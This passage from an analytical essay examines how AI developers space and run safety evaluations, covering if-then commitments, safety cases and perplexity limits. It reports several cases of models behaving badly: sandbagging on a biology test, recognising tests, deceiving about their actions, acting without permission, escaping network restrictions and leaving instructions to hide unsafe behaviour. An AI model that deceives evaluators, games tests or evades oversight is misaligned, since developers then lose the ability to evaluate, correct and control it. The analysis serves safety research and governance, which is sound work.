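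A fivefold increase includes one or two rounds of testing on a 4x schedule, compared with two or three on a 2x schedule. In-context learning is very different from scheming, so the fivefold range may not apply to scheming. But if models learn to deceive over a similarly narrow range, a developer testing at 4x might get only one chance to examine a model that is still bad at deceiving, and could waste it on a faulty test.

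### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 is a well-known case of an if-then commitment taking effect. The evaluation round gathered evidence on biological risk through an uplift trial and several other tests. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, telling TIME that Anthropic's modelling suggested someone might be able to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

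Because Anthropic couldn't rule out the danger, it released the model with stronger safeguards, but it doesn't seem to have stopped training. Version 2.2 of its policy called for a pause in training comparable models only if the stricter security wasn't ready, and a search found no report that Anthropic paused a run.

If-then commitments should work like this, since a developer that has its safeguards ready in time has no reason to stop. The decision is less reassuring to someone worried about scheming, because better security makes the weights harder to steal but doesn't help the developer find out whether its next model is deceiving it.

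In 2023 Anthropic planned a stronger link between steps, promising to define the next safety level, ASL-4, and the tests that would give warning of it before it trained ASL-3 models. Obsolete points out that when Anthropic released Opus 4, its policy had general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but no detailed warning tests. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

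The original promise required Anthropic to know how to recognise the next level of danger before it entered the current one. Without that promise, the company could enter a level first and work out the tests for the next one later. This made its policy less incremental, even though the 4x interval stayed the same.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's finding in August 2026 that Astra might have reached the Critical level interfered much more with training. The company paused some Astra work. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered evidence from smaller experiments, which is close to what supporters of incremental scaling want.

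But no compute interval caused this, because OpenAI had removed its 2x trigger 16 months earlier. A step depends on a test only if a bad enough result would stop it, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have said what result would have kept the large run on hold.

Outside testers had little time to gather evidence on biological risks. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio agreed to examine Astra for five business days, reduced the scope of its assessment and then received only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, at least 20 are often necessary.

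The decision on the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, depended more clearly on test results. OpenAI scrapped its planned release after internal testing. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, for instance about which actions it had taken, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. thezvi reports that OpenAI still hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning, so the test results stopped the release and changed the training but did not end it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business. OpenAI might therefore have made the same decision without a safety framework, simply because customers would have disliked the model.

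That September, OpenAI also stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got around its network restrictions, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. As with the Hugging Face break-in, the company reacted to something its models had done, not to a score from a scheduled evaluation.

### What a round can reveal about scheming

Developers designed most of their early rounds to measure how much a model could help an attacker. They added scheming later, with weaker commitments. Anthropic's 2023 policy warned that a future model might conceal its abilities. Google DeepMind added deceptive alignment to the second version of its framework in February 2025. Two months later, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* listed sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and undermining safeguards as research categories, which don't have the same status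 as the risks OpenAI formally tracks. By February 2026, Anthropic had also promised sabotage risk reports. OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework covers loss of control, including some risks from models it uses only internally. So an older policy's promise of an evaluation at every interval doesn't mean that those rounds looked for scheming.

Evaluators often test for scheming by putting a model in a situation where deception would help it. If the model behaves well because it recognises the test, the result is weak evidence of how it would behave in real use.

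In March 2025, Apollo Research described an experiment in which its researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a biology test along with evidence that scoring too well would lead them to make it "unlearn" what it knew. In one version, the model mentioned being evaluated 33% of the time. eWeek's *AI Caught ‘Scheming’ on Ethics Test* describes a case in which the model wrote several wrong answers, then reasoned that it was probably facing a test of ethics and should answer correctly, so an evaluator who looked only at the final answers would have judged it honest.

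Recognition can also increase during training. Apollo and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental run. Suppose that a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. The measured rate of deception is then

measured rate = true rate × (1 − r)

where r is the share of tests the model recognises. At 20.6%, the tests miss about a fifth of the deception, which a developer can allow for. At 90%, they miss nine-tenths of it. If the true rate stayed at 10% throughout that run, the measured rate would fall from 9.8% to 7.9%, and the developer might think the model had become more honest. Researchers can also miss recognition that a model doesn't write down, so the real value of r may be higher.

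OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that models were becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in contexts where they believe nobody is watching.

Capability tests can still help if the model isn't yet able to deceive, as Hubinger argued in 2023. Passing a well-made test shows that a model has the capability, but a model can fail on purpose. If it can't yet underperform convincingly, its failures are genuine too, and the developer can rely on all the results. Once a model can deceive well, the developer can no longer rely on its failures.

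Models in 2026 seem to be somewhere in between. During its training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI found the instructions, so the model hadn't hidden them well.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that there was fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks for any very long-term goal. Sol's instructions are hard to reconcile with this if they were for later models, but less so if they were only for later stages of the same task. Mallen also said that it was very difficult for researchers to learn much about other settings from evaluation results.

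### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators have usually seen models only after training and shortly before release. Some evaluators think this isn't enough because they can't test for scheming during training, according to 24-ore's *OpenAI vendos gjashtë vlerësues të Apollo Research brenda kompanisë*, an Albanian summary of TechCrunch's reporting. The summary also says that safety researchers, some of them from Apollo, argued that OpenAI could have avoided the Hugging Face incident if outside evaluators had been monitoring its tests from inside the company.

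They are right that a check on a finished model wouldn't have covered this incident, because the agents broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own evaluations. It is less certain that outsiders would have prevented it. They would have had to notice the danger in time, then either stop the evaluation on their own authority or persuade someone else to stop it.

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to a trial with four outside groups. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining four claims:

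- Training didn't give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming don't elicit subversion.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Both groups can examine checkpoints saved during training, so they could see changes that a single test of the final model can't show, such as a model recognising more tests as the run goes on.

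In the trial, OpenAI lets Apollo examine only agreed models, periods and questions, and speak only to employees the company has authorised. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. Three former OpenAI safety researchers saw these terms as a retreat from Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. thezvi welcomed the trial but agreed that the terms were a retreat, and pointed out that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

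This omission matters for evaluation intervals. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that in September Amodei proposed embedded evaluators to verify that companies keep their safety commitments and to help assess training processes as well as finished models. Such an evaluator could confirm that a developer held a round at 4x and did not resume training before the results came in. Anthropic has given employee-like access to evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture, although NPR notes that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools.

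### Safety cases and stage reviews

OpenAI now ties its checks to decisions, such as whether to begin a training run. In September 2026, it proposed that developers write a safety case before they even begin frontier reinforcement learning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case, an idea from safety-critical industries, as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Several senior managers would review it, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Developers would also track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and would set thresholds at which this would block further work.

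On paper, this ties the next step to evidence more firmly than Anthropic's 4x rule, which required a test but let training continue unless the result was alarming. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and that its guidelines cover only reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. The company evaluates both the model and its safeguards. During research it relies more on isolation and monitoring, because it is less certain of the model's alignment.

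Neither the safety cases nor the stage reviews appear to include a compute multiple, so the size of each step depends on the run or stage it covers. One reinforcement learning run might use ten times as much compute as another, yet each would need only one safety case. A developer could fix this by stating how much compute growth a safety case covers and writing a new one before the run exceeds that amount.

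Continuous monitoring makes up for some of this. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern being raised. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This lets the company respond much faster than any evaluation interval would, but monitoring is much less useful for discovering a dangerous ability that the model hasn't used.

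Anthropic has also made the timing of its next pre-training run depend on its own judgement of safety. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* quotes Amodei as promising to extend the postponement "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress". Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* adds that the company is assessing the safety and monitorability of significant algorithmic advances before using them in training. These assessments could catch a change in methods that an evaluation interval based on compute might miss.

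Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that such judgements should set the pace. He thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid contested decisions about which models to block, though he supports giving governments the power to block them. He prefers limiting the compute companies can use for AI research. Such a limit avoids disputes over what a test result means, but it doesn't make the next step depend on evidence from the last. His group's modelling suggests that Anthropic's six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this slightly underestimates the delay.

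### Proposed limits on pre-training

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed something closer to an evaluation interval. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggests that developers agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before passing it, with further limits to follow. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, another way of expressing the cross-entropy loss that Anthropic suggested using in 2023.

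Log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

If developers adopted these limits, they would restrict the size of each step and make the next one depend on evidence. They would also address scheming more directly than a compute interval does. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour. But Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out. His argument also exposes a gap in OpenAI's safety cases, which cover reinforcement learning, because he thinks surprising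 new abilities come mainly from pre-training.

A limit on perplexity alone would have missed much of the progress of recent years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that OpenAI's pre-training scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the gains came from post-training and reasoning. Pachocki accepts that reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. He also expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger gains in intelligence as the score approaches its unknown minimum. Developers who measure their steps by perplexity would therefore have to take smaller steps as models improved, and set a separate limit for post-training.
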